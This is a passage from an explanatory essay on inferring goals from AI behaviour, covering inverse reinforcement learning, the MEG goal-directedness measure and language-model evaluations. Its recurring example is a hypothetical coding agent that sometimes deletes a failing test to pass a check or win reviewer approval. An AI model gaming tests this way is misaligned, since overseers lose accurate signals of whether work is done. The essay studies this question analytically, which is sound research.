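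### A utility function for any behaviour

For any policy, there is a utility function that the policy maximises. If π(s) is the action a system takes in situation s, define

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The system gets the maximum score of 1 at every step. If it sometimes acts at random, the function can give 1 to every action it might take. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) includes this function among the degenerate explanations of a person's behaviour. The same function fits the coding agent, a mouse running in circles and Dennett's lectern just as well.

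We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximises some utility function. Like a new goal attributed after each act, R_π gives us no shorter description of the system's behaviour and no way to predict it, because we have to know what the system will do in a situation before we can say what R_π rewards there. Calling a system a utility maximiser is informative only when we limit which utility functions count.

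### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that earn reward, a number it receives after each step. A *reward function* assigns these numbers, so it is a utility function applied one step at a time. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

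*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from an observed policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed three ways of doing this and found the same difficulty in all of them, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The simplest is a constant reward. If every outcome is worth 5, a mouse that always goes to the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it are both behaving optimally.

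The constant reward is a problem only if we assume that the system acts optimally and assume nothing about how it breaks ties. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the problem does not arise in maximum-entropy models, where a system chooses better actions more often and equally good ones equally often. A mouse with a constant reward would then turn each way half the time, so a constant reward could not explain a mouse that always finds the cheese. Ng and Russell instead preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it gives no evidence that the system's own goal has a wide margin.

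Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which policies are optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. As in Davidson's case of Fahrenheit and Celsius, there is no need to ask which set of numbers the system really has.

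### Rational with one goal, or anti-rational with the opposite

All of this assumes that the system is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They were thinking of an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent. They explain a policy π in two parts, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

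Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line, since we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. With the coding agent's two actions, the possibilities include these:

| Planner | Reward for repairing | Reward for deleting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Repairs |
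| Takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Repairs |
| Always repairs, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Repairs |
| Always repairs, whatever the rewards | 0 | 1 | Repairs |

Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), where R is the reward. If p seeks higher reward, −p seeks lower reward. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R), and an agent that seeks to lower −R behaves exactly like one that seeks to raise R. This is true in every environment, so observing the agent elsewhere will never distinguish the two explanations.

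The difference matters to anyone who acts on the agent's behalf. Deleting the test causes a loss of 1 if the agent wants the code repaired, and repairing the code causes the same loss if the agent has the opposite goal. A helper who repairs the code with probability q and otherwise deletes the test has an expected loss of 1 − q in the first case and q in the second. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/2, where both equal 1/2. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt a more general result that, for any policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

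Scientists often choose the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Adding just two minus signs turns a program for the pair (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), so simplicity gives no basis for choosing between a goal and its opposite.

It doesn't favour the sensible pair over "it just does π" either. Given any pair that fits, we can run the planner on the reward function to get π, and a few more lines turn π into a planner that ignores rewards. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the planner that always does π, combined with a reward of zero. (This holds in any programming language that can express such steps briefly. Someone could invent a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest name of all.)

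Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how each human bias distorts each choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture seems less plausible for some machines than for people. A chess program that searches for checkmate has a sensible description that is roughly as simple as "it just does π".

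An agent that adjusts what it does so that the code gets repaired has that goal by definition, so we can't describe it as an anti-rational agent that wants the opposite and always fails. Dennett makes the same choice when he starts by treating the system as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles *normative assumptions*, which concern what counts as roughly rational and cannot come from observation alone. People often agree about one another's preferences and lapses, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

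A partly rational agent is much harder to interpret. Suppose an agent repairs the code in 95 of 100 cases and deletes the test in the other five. We could say that it wants correct code and sometimes slips, or that it never slips and wanted both the repairs and the deletions. If we assume perfect rationality, we have to accept the second interpretation, which gives the agent a very strange goal. If we allow some incompetence, we have to say how much, and we can't determine that from the 100 cases.

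### Choosing the environments

If we accept that a system is rational, we can learn a great deal about its goals by watching it in more than one environment. Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a grid of squares with walls. In the first maze, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This behaviour fits an agent that values only x, but also one that gives some value to a square y that lies on many of these paths. Moving the walls shows that the agent values y, and in a further maze it goes to y whenever y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

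The choice between 4 steps and 11 also sets a minimum on the value of y relative to x. If γ is 0.8, the rate Amin and Singh used in their simulations, and the agent stays where it arrives, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, as much as x.

Amin and Singh then suppose that the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. The procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choices eliminate half the candidates for the best state, and repeating this leaves one. Find the worst state in the same way.
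2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjust the odds until it is indifferent, which shows where that state lies between the two.

Each experiment tests many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of one per cent, about 27 experiments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to adjust the odds. By contrast, the best single-maze method in Amin and Singh's simulations misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, when the most valuable square was worth 10.

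Such experiments are much more realistic for an AI system in a simulated world than for a mouse. But the procedure assumes that the agent acts optimally, that its rewards depend only on its current state, and that the experimenter sees its choice in every state. It also never rules out a constant reward, since any behaviour is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward in every state. Amin and Singh do not require their method to identify such an agent.

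### How far a small mistake can mislead

The 21 per cent figure depends on the discount rate. With γ at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the same choice implies that y is worth at least 48 per cent of x. Every method of inferring rewards needs some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that most methods assume a fixed discount rate and neutrality towards risk, while people seem to have neither. A wrong reward function matters when the aim is to find out what someone wants, though they add that it may do no harm if the aim is only to copy the person's behaviour.

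*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, examines how much error a slightly wrong assumption can cause in the inferred reward function. They compare reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, no one can guarantee that the inferred reward function is within 0.5 of the true one.

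One of their examples shows why. Imagine a robot that can go straight to a depot or stop at a charging point on the way. Here are two reward functions, with numbers added for illustration:

| | Travelling to the charging point | Going on to the depot | Value of stopping if γ = 0.90 | Value of stopping if γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal B | 901 | −1,000 | 901 − 900 = 1 | 901 − 910 = −9 |

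The robot stops to charge. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.90 finds that goals A and B explain this equally well, and may settle on B. But if γ is really 0.91, a robot with goal B would have gone straight to the depot. If the two large rewards are made even larger, a smaller error in γ is enough to cause the same reversal.

A similar theorem covers mistakes about where actions lead. A bet that wins 1,000 on heads and loses 1,000 on tails is worth nothing on average if the probability of heads is 50 per cent, but 20 if it is 51 per cent. So an observer who is slightly wrong about the odds can be badly wrong about whether an agent with that reward function would want to bet. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead. Two coding agents that repair the code 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time may have opposite preferences, and it takes very many trials to tell them apart. But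 in the standard models, a mistake about how randomly the system acts does no harm, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

These theorems concern the worst case. Goal B is peculiar, and few people would think of attributing it to a robot. Skalse and Abate mention an empirical study by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong assumptions about behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward but better assumptions reduced them. The theorems show that we can't count on better assumptions to reduce the error in general. If we dismiss goal B, we are relying on a view about what robots are likely to want, which we didn't get from the robot's behaviour.

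### Limiting what a goal can be about

We can make such a view explicit by restricting which outcomes a goal may concern. Suppose a mouse can stay in any of three rooms but walks round them forever. R_π explains this by rewarding each move. If a goal may concern only which room the mouse is in, the walking makes sense only if the mouse values all three rooms equally, since otherwise it would do better to stay in the most valuable one. With this restriction, the mouse's behaviour can refute the claim that it is pursuing a goal, which no behaviour could do if R_π were allowed.

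The mouse may still have a goal that the restriction excludes, such as exercise. Skalse and Abate make the same point about reward functions. Narrowing the set of reward functions could rule out examples like goal B, but it helps only if the set still contains the true one.

For language models, restricting rewards to states achieves very little by itself. Everything a model writes becomes part of the conversation, so the state of the conversation includes all the model's past actions. A reward for states in which the model has written exactly what it wrote is R_π again. To avoid this, an observer has to name outcomes that the model could bring about in several ways, such as a file no longer existing or a user having changed their mind.

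### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Even if we know a system's goal, we may not know what it will do in a new environment, because we don't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a system chooses whatever its *world model* predicts will have the best results. They represent the world model as a set of cause-and-effect relations, but don't claim that the system's internals have this form. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

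*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the view that behaviour alone does not determine an agent's goal. It proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied range of goals requiring several steps must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also shows how to recover that model from the agent's policy and goals. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and a world model. In both cases the observer needs two of the three to work out the third, and behaviour supplies only the policy.

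Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients as possible healthy. In training, 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Across all patients, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. The system must now treat people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. It seems obvious that the system will choose treatment 1.

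In fact nobody can tell. People whose blood pressure is naturally at that level may differ from people whom the drug has brought to it, and the training data do not show how the treatments would work for the other 60 per cent if their blood pressure changed. To find the limits, suppose that a treatment works for none of these people, and then that it works for all of them:

- Treatment 1 works for at least 40 per cent of patients and at most 40 + 60 = 100 per cent.
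- Treatment 0 works for at least 20 per cent and at most 20 + 60 = 80 per cent.

An observer can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. Here the ranges overlap, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on all the training data. In one, treatment 1 would cure 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 would cure 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 would cure 40 per cent and treatment 0 would cure 80 per cent, and the system would choose treatment 0.

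Their general bounds have the same form. The observer learns only from training cases that already resemble the new situation, and every other case could go either way. If more than two-thirds of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the lowest possible figure for treatment 1 would exceed the highest for treatment 0, and the system's choice would be certain. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the ranges. But if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed and the observer does not know how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

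These calculations assume the goal is known. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned a goal that usually, but not always, matches the intended one. If the system has at least a 90 per cent probability of counting a patient as healthy when the intended measure does, the bounds are wider. If the two measures are unconnected, the bounds disappear. A similar result holds for one definition of fairness, on which a system is fair if it expects the same benefit for a person as it would if they had belonged to another group. Observed behaviour can neither establish nor rule out that the system believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

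The limits matter most for situations that nobody can test in advance. A developer who can put the medical system in a realistic simulation of the new patients can see which treatment it picks.

### Is there a fact about the goal?

Most of these results concern what an observer can know, although they may look like a mathematical version of quus. Amin and Singh assume that the agent in the maze either values y or does not, and that another maze can show which. Similarly, the medical system has one world model or the other, and it will choose one of the treatments. More experiments would not answer Kripke's sceptic, because he already grants every fact about what Ann has done and would do.

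Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem comes closer to Kripke's argument, because it also assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. Deciding which part of a policy comes from the reward function and which from a faulty planner is much like deciding which of Ann's answers are mistakes when she sometimes forgets to carry. But the theorem shows only that the policy doesn't settle the matter, even if we prefer simpler explanations. It leaves open whether other facts could, such as the system's internal workings or what training selected it to do.

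What it means to claim that a system has goal A rather than goal B depends on how the two goals differ. If they differ only in their units, there is nothing to disagree about. If they lead to different behaviour in some situation, the claim has a clear meaning, and anyone who makes it should be able to name the situation. Until someone has observed the system in that situation, or found other evidence of what it would do, researchers should report only that its behaviour fits both goals.

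If goals A and B lead to the same behaviour everywhere, the claim that a system really has A rather than B must be about something besides behaviour. An interpretationist can reject B if it requires assuming that the system is absurdly incompetent, as the anti-rational goal does, and otherwise say that both attributions are equally good. Someone who thinks that only one is true has to say what makes it true. For the agent that deleted five tests in a hundred, that means giving a reason to count the deletions as mistakes without assuming that the agent wants correct code.

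## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

If a coding agent repairs the code in 95 cases out of 100, an observer who thinks that it wants correct code will predict a repair every time and usually be right. Dennett would count this predictive success in favour of attributing the goal, but he gave no way to measure it. MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which is how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

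### How the measure works

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and the outcomes that the system might care about, and write down a utility function over those outcomes.
2. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score that an observer would get by treating every action as equally likely.

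The second step is needed because a goal predicts nothing until we say how well the system pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume perfect play. They build a model for every level of competence, and choose the most random policy at each level so as to assume nothing else about the system. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness, hence the name.)

For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

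π_β(a | s) = exp(β × U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, s))

Here U(a, s) is the average utility of taking action a in situation s, and the sum is over all available actions a′. β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy takes the best action more often. In longer tasks, U(a, s) must also include the utility of later outcomes.

To score a prediction, take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the system took. This is 0 if the model was certain of that action and falls further below 0 the less the model expected it. The whole measure is then

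MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where E_π averages over what the system does, the sum covers all its decisions, and n is the number of actions available at each one.

### The mouse in numbers

Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right equally often, and the mouse moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The model gives a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β) to a move towards the cheese, which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. Its average score is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

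The same calculation works for other mice. The last column gives roughly how many trials it takes on average for the evidence to favour the goal over guessing by 100 to 1.

| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG | Trials for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 920 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 10 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.69 | 7 |

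The score rises slowly at first. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about as much to it as going from 0.95 to 1, because a model that predicts perfect behaviour is penalised heavily if the system makes even one mistake.

For this mouse, MEG is Dennett's compression test applied to moves instead of dots. Dividing the score of 0.19 by ln 2 converts it to 0.28 bits, which is exactly how much compression saves per dot in his bar-code picture with 20 per cent noise.

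Regular behaviour alone is not enough for a positive score. A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because it reaches the cheese only half the time.

### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. Doubling the utilities, so that getting the cheese is worth +2 and missing it −2, halves the best-fitting β and leaves everything else the same. With a simpler method that fixed β at 1, the scale would matter. A mouse that always finds the cheese would get an accuracy of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, so it would seem to want the cheese more only because the observer had used bigger numbers.

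The score also has limits. It is never below 0, which is what completely random behaviour gets, and never above the sum of ln n over all the decisions. A system gets the maximum if its policy is the only best one for the goal, or the only worst one. (A score of 0 doesn't prove that there is no goal, since a good player of rock-paper-scissors may act at random.)

Finally, a system scores 0 for any goal about an outcome it can't influence. Nothing the mouse does affects the weather, so all its policies have the same expected utility for a goal about the weather. The most random policy with that expected utility is to act completely at random, so the goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing.

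A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 95 per cent of the time gets the same score, 0.49, as one that moves towards it 95 per cent of the time, but with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because neither mouse's record looks like an accident, though they add that one could put a minus sign in front of the score when a system does worse than chance. A high score therefore shows that the mouse's behaviour is related to the cheese, but choosing between a goal and its opposite still requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

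An observer with no particular goal to test can search a whole class of utility functions and report the highest score. In the mouse and cheese example, rescaling a utility function makes no difference, so there are only three to try: the mouse prefers to get the cheese, prefers to miss it, or doesn't care.

Suppose the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese. Another theorem shows that, if the observer may choose any utility function over each outcome, the mouse's score for cheese is at least as high as its score for hunger. A system with a goal for next week will therefore also seem goal-directed about whatever has to happen tomorrow to achieve it. This also means that a high score for cheese doesn't show that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake.

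### Results in a gridworld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its chosen move would take it. The goal square gives a reward of +10, each cliff square −10, and every other square −1.

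In the first experiment, the agent made a certain share of its moves at random and otherwise took the best action. A small neural network searched for the utility function over squares that gave the highest score. The table gives some of the scores.

| Share of random moves | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
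| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards 0 as the agent becomes more random, as they should. The gap between them is more surprising, since the agent pursued the true reward whenever it didn't move at random. The likely reason is that the model assigns lower probability to worse mistakes, while this agent is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the utility function with the highest score need not be the one the system is built to pursue, and the result depends on what kind of mistakes the observer expects.

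The second experiment used only perfect policies but enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four. The true reward scored 37.8 with one goal square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four. When more policies do well, good performance is weaker evidence of a goal. The network's search still found utility functions that scored between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better. For the one-square goal, the search reached only 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues warn that such a search may miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

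### Agents and devices

Random guessing is an easy rival to beat. Someone who wants to exclude thermostats might ask that a goal also predict better than a simple mechanical rule, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made that comparison with Bayes' rule. They give even odds at the start to two hypotheses. The system may be an *agent*, which acts to reach a goal, or a *device*, which simply responds to its inputs. After watching the system, the observer calculates

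P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a maze with four coloured balloons. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and takes a best route to it, apart from some random errors. A device looks up each move in a table, using only what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 24 combinations of these inputs and four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴, or roughly 280 trillion, possible tables even before allowing for errors.

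The numbers below are negative logarithms of probabilities, so the hypothesis with the lower number predicts the behaviour better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
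| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight route, the difference of about 6.9 makes an agent roughly 940 times as likely as a device. The result for switching depends on allowing agents to change their minds. If they can't, the agent's number is 92.1 and a device is the more likely explanation.

A rule of turning whenever a wall is in front explains the wall-follower's moves without a goal, though someone watching it might say that it wants to avoid walls. But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because Orseau and colleagues considered only balloons as possible goals, not avoiding walls.

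This method can assign a high probability to a hypothesis that predicts poorly if the alternative predicts even worse. In the random case, it gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device, but treating all four moves as equally likely gives 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. MEG, by contrast, is 0 for a randomly moving system. It therefore makes sense to compare a goal with both guessing and a mechanism.

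The result also depends on which devices the observer considers and how likely each one is beforehand. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the boundary between agent and device, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. One of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo only maps positions to moves, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. If any computer program may count as a device, some program will simulate the agent, and the agent hypothesis can then outscore the device hypothesis by no more than the length of that simulator's description.

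*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of producing a policy: picking one at random, and picking a reward function at random and then finding a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate the ratio of the two probabilities, and policies that stayed put less and kept more states within reach tended to score higher. They also fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B, some to predict every token and others to predict only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. A classifier given the copies' internal activity could partly tell them apart. This shows that different training leaves different traces in a model, but calling any of those traces goal-directedness would take a further argument.

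Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's internal workings are consistent with its having beliefs, updating them and acting optimally on them. Their test doesn't compare predictions. It gives a clear answer when it applies, but requiring optimal action seems too strict for a mouse that makes a mistake one time in five.

### Ability and effort

One mouse correctly smells which side the cheese is on 80 per cent of the time, and always goes to the side where it thinks the cheese is. Another always smells the correct side but goes there only 80 per cent of the time. If the observer records only where the cheese was and where each mouse went, both mice have a MEG of 0.19, although the first pursues the cheese more consistently.

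Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a system uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the system does no better than chance. If a mouse earns +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, random moves earn 0 on average and both mice earn 0.6. The first mouse could earn at most 0.6 with its nose, so it scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The second could earn 1, so it scores 0.6 / 1 = 0.6.

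Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models stacked virtual blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For a 7.5-centimetre block, one reading is typically off by about 0.75 centimetres, and the average of nine readings by about 0.25.

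There were four tasks:

- Build the highest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- Given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- Work out the two towers and also build them, with a 20 per cent chance that any action turns into a random one and a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears.
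- Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately. For example, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size but otherwise chose as well as possible. They ran every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks, and ran 10,000 simulations for each setting.

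Most models did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and mostly kept that order in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

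One rival explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, so length isn't the full explanation. Another possibility, that developers had also trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, is harder to rule out. A model that stops measuring early may be balancing two goals rather than pursuing one with little effort.

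Newer models have replaced all eight, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting limit is that the method takes the goal from the prompt, so it can show how hard a model works at an assigned task, but not what the model would pursue without one.

### Are these measures objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard base part of their case against objective measurement on the maze with no cheese and the maze with a black hole, where MEG gives every mouse a score of 0. The theorem about influence applies to the black hole too. Although the mouse chooses how to reach it, all its policies have the same expected utility, so guessing is again the only model left.

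Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in the maze without cheese, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it is not a problem if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, because no trial in that maze could provide any evidence.

The verdict in the black-hole example does depend on how the observer describes the outcomes. If the description includes which side the mouse enters from, a mouse that always enters from the left scores 0.69.

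Their objection about granularity is more serious. Suppose a coding agent repairs the code 95 per cent of the time and otherwise deletes the failing test, and its reviewer approves every repair and rejects every deletion. The agent scores 0.49 for the goal of correct code and 0.49 for the goal of approval. It scores 0 for the goal of having no failing tests, because both actions achieve that. The measure therefore rules out the third goal, but neither it nor any other formula could distinguish the first two unless the agent is also observed with a reviewer who approves bad code.

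Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in one maze, where each can see the other's moves. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. When each mouse's best move depends on the other's, the standard approach is to look for an equilibrium, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. An observer can avoid this by treating the second mouse as part of the first mouse's surroundings and measuring the first mouse's score against that opponent. This should work for two trained systems that no longer change. It works much less well if each keeps adapting to the other, and the score may not carry over to a new opponent.

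Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify a network's goal from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that the weights contain no recognisable sign of it, though they allow that their classifiers may have been the wrong kind. Either way, the result is no objection to MEG, which is calculated from behaviour. Running one of these networks on a few examples would probably show which task it had learned. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal.

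They still accept that such scores can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings.

### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues admit that their measure depends heavily on which outcomes the observer chooses. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, the trivial utility function gives every deterministic policy the maximum score, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

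In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to find its way to a goal square in mazes, some of which contained a key and a locked door. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Someone who scored the model only on reaching the goal square would have attributed these moves to noise.

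The score also depends on which situations the system meets, even if its policy stays the same. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 if the cheese is equally often on each side, 0.37 if the cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time, and the maximum of 0.69 if it is always on the left. In longer tasks, two systems that differ only in their first move may end up in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the situation might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit.

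Calculating the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. The calculation may also be infeasible for large systems.

### Could a score be a threshold?

No fixed score could serve as the threshold for having a goal. A score of 0.69 is perfect for one choice between two actions, but a system that chooses among four actions twenty times could score up to 20 × ln 4 = 27.7. Dividing by the maximum possible score helps only a little. In CliffWorld, the perfect policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 16.8 when it was three, so a cut-off of 25 would imply that only the first agent had a goal, even though both pursued theirs perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues intended a graded measure and set no cut-off.

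*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that any measurement of agency depends on a frame, which includes where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without such a principle, even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output could have the goal of giving it. The paper calls the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because someone who wants to know whether a coding agent will delete tests has a good reason to choose outcomes that involve tests. Once the observer has fixed the frame, the score no longer depends on anyone's opinion.

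With enough trials, even a weak tendency can meet a threshold for strong evidence. The mouse that moves towards the cheese 55 per cent of the time would meet it after about 920 trials, so the observer should report both the strength of the tendency and the number of trials.

Interpretationism also leaves the threshold open, requiring only that beliefs and desires predict a system's actions "sufficiently well". Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, started from that phrase and tested beliefs with a method that would also work for goals. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases, for example whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly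 about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. They conclude that belief is a useful idea for the capable models, but they don't give a minimum score for it to be useful.

Their method guards against the risk that a search for the best utility function will fit accidents in a small sample. An observer can prevent this by choosing the goal on some trials and testing it on others. It is reasonable to require that the goal predict the new trials better than guessing and better than any mechanical rule of similar simplicity. Because this test is a comparison and doesn't require a fixed score, it works for tasks of any size. The left-turning mouse shows why both comparisons matter. If the cheese is on the left 90 per cent of the time, wanting cheese predicts the mouse's moves much better than guessing does,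 but "it turns left" predicts every one of them.

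## Testing a goal by changing the situation and looking inside

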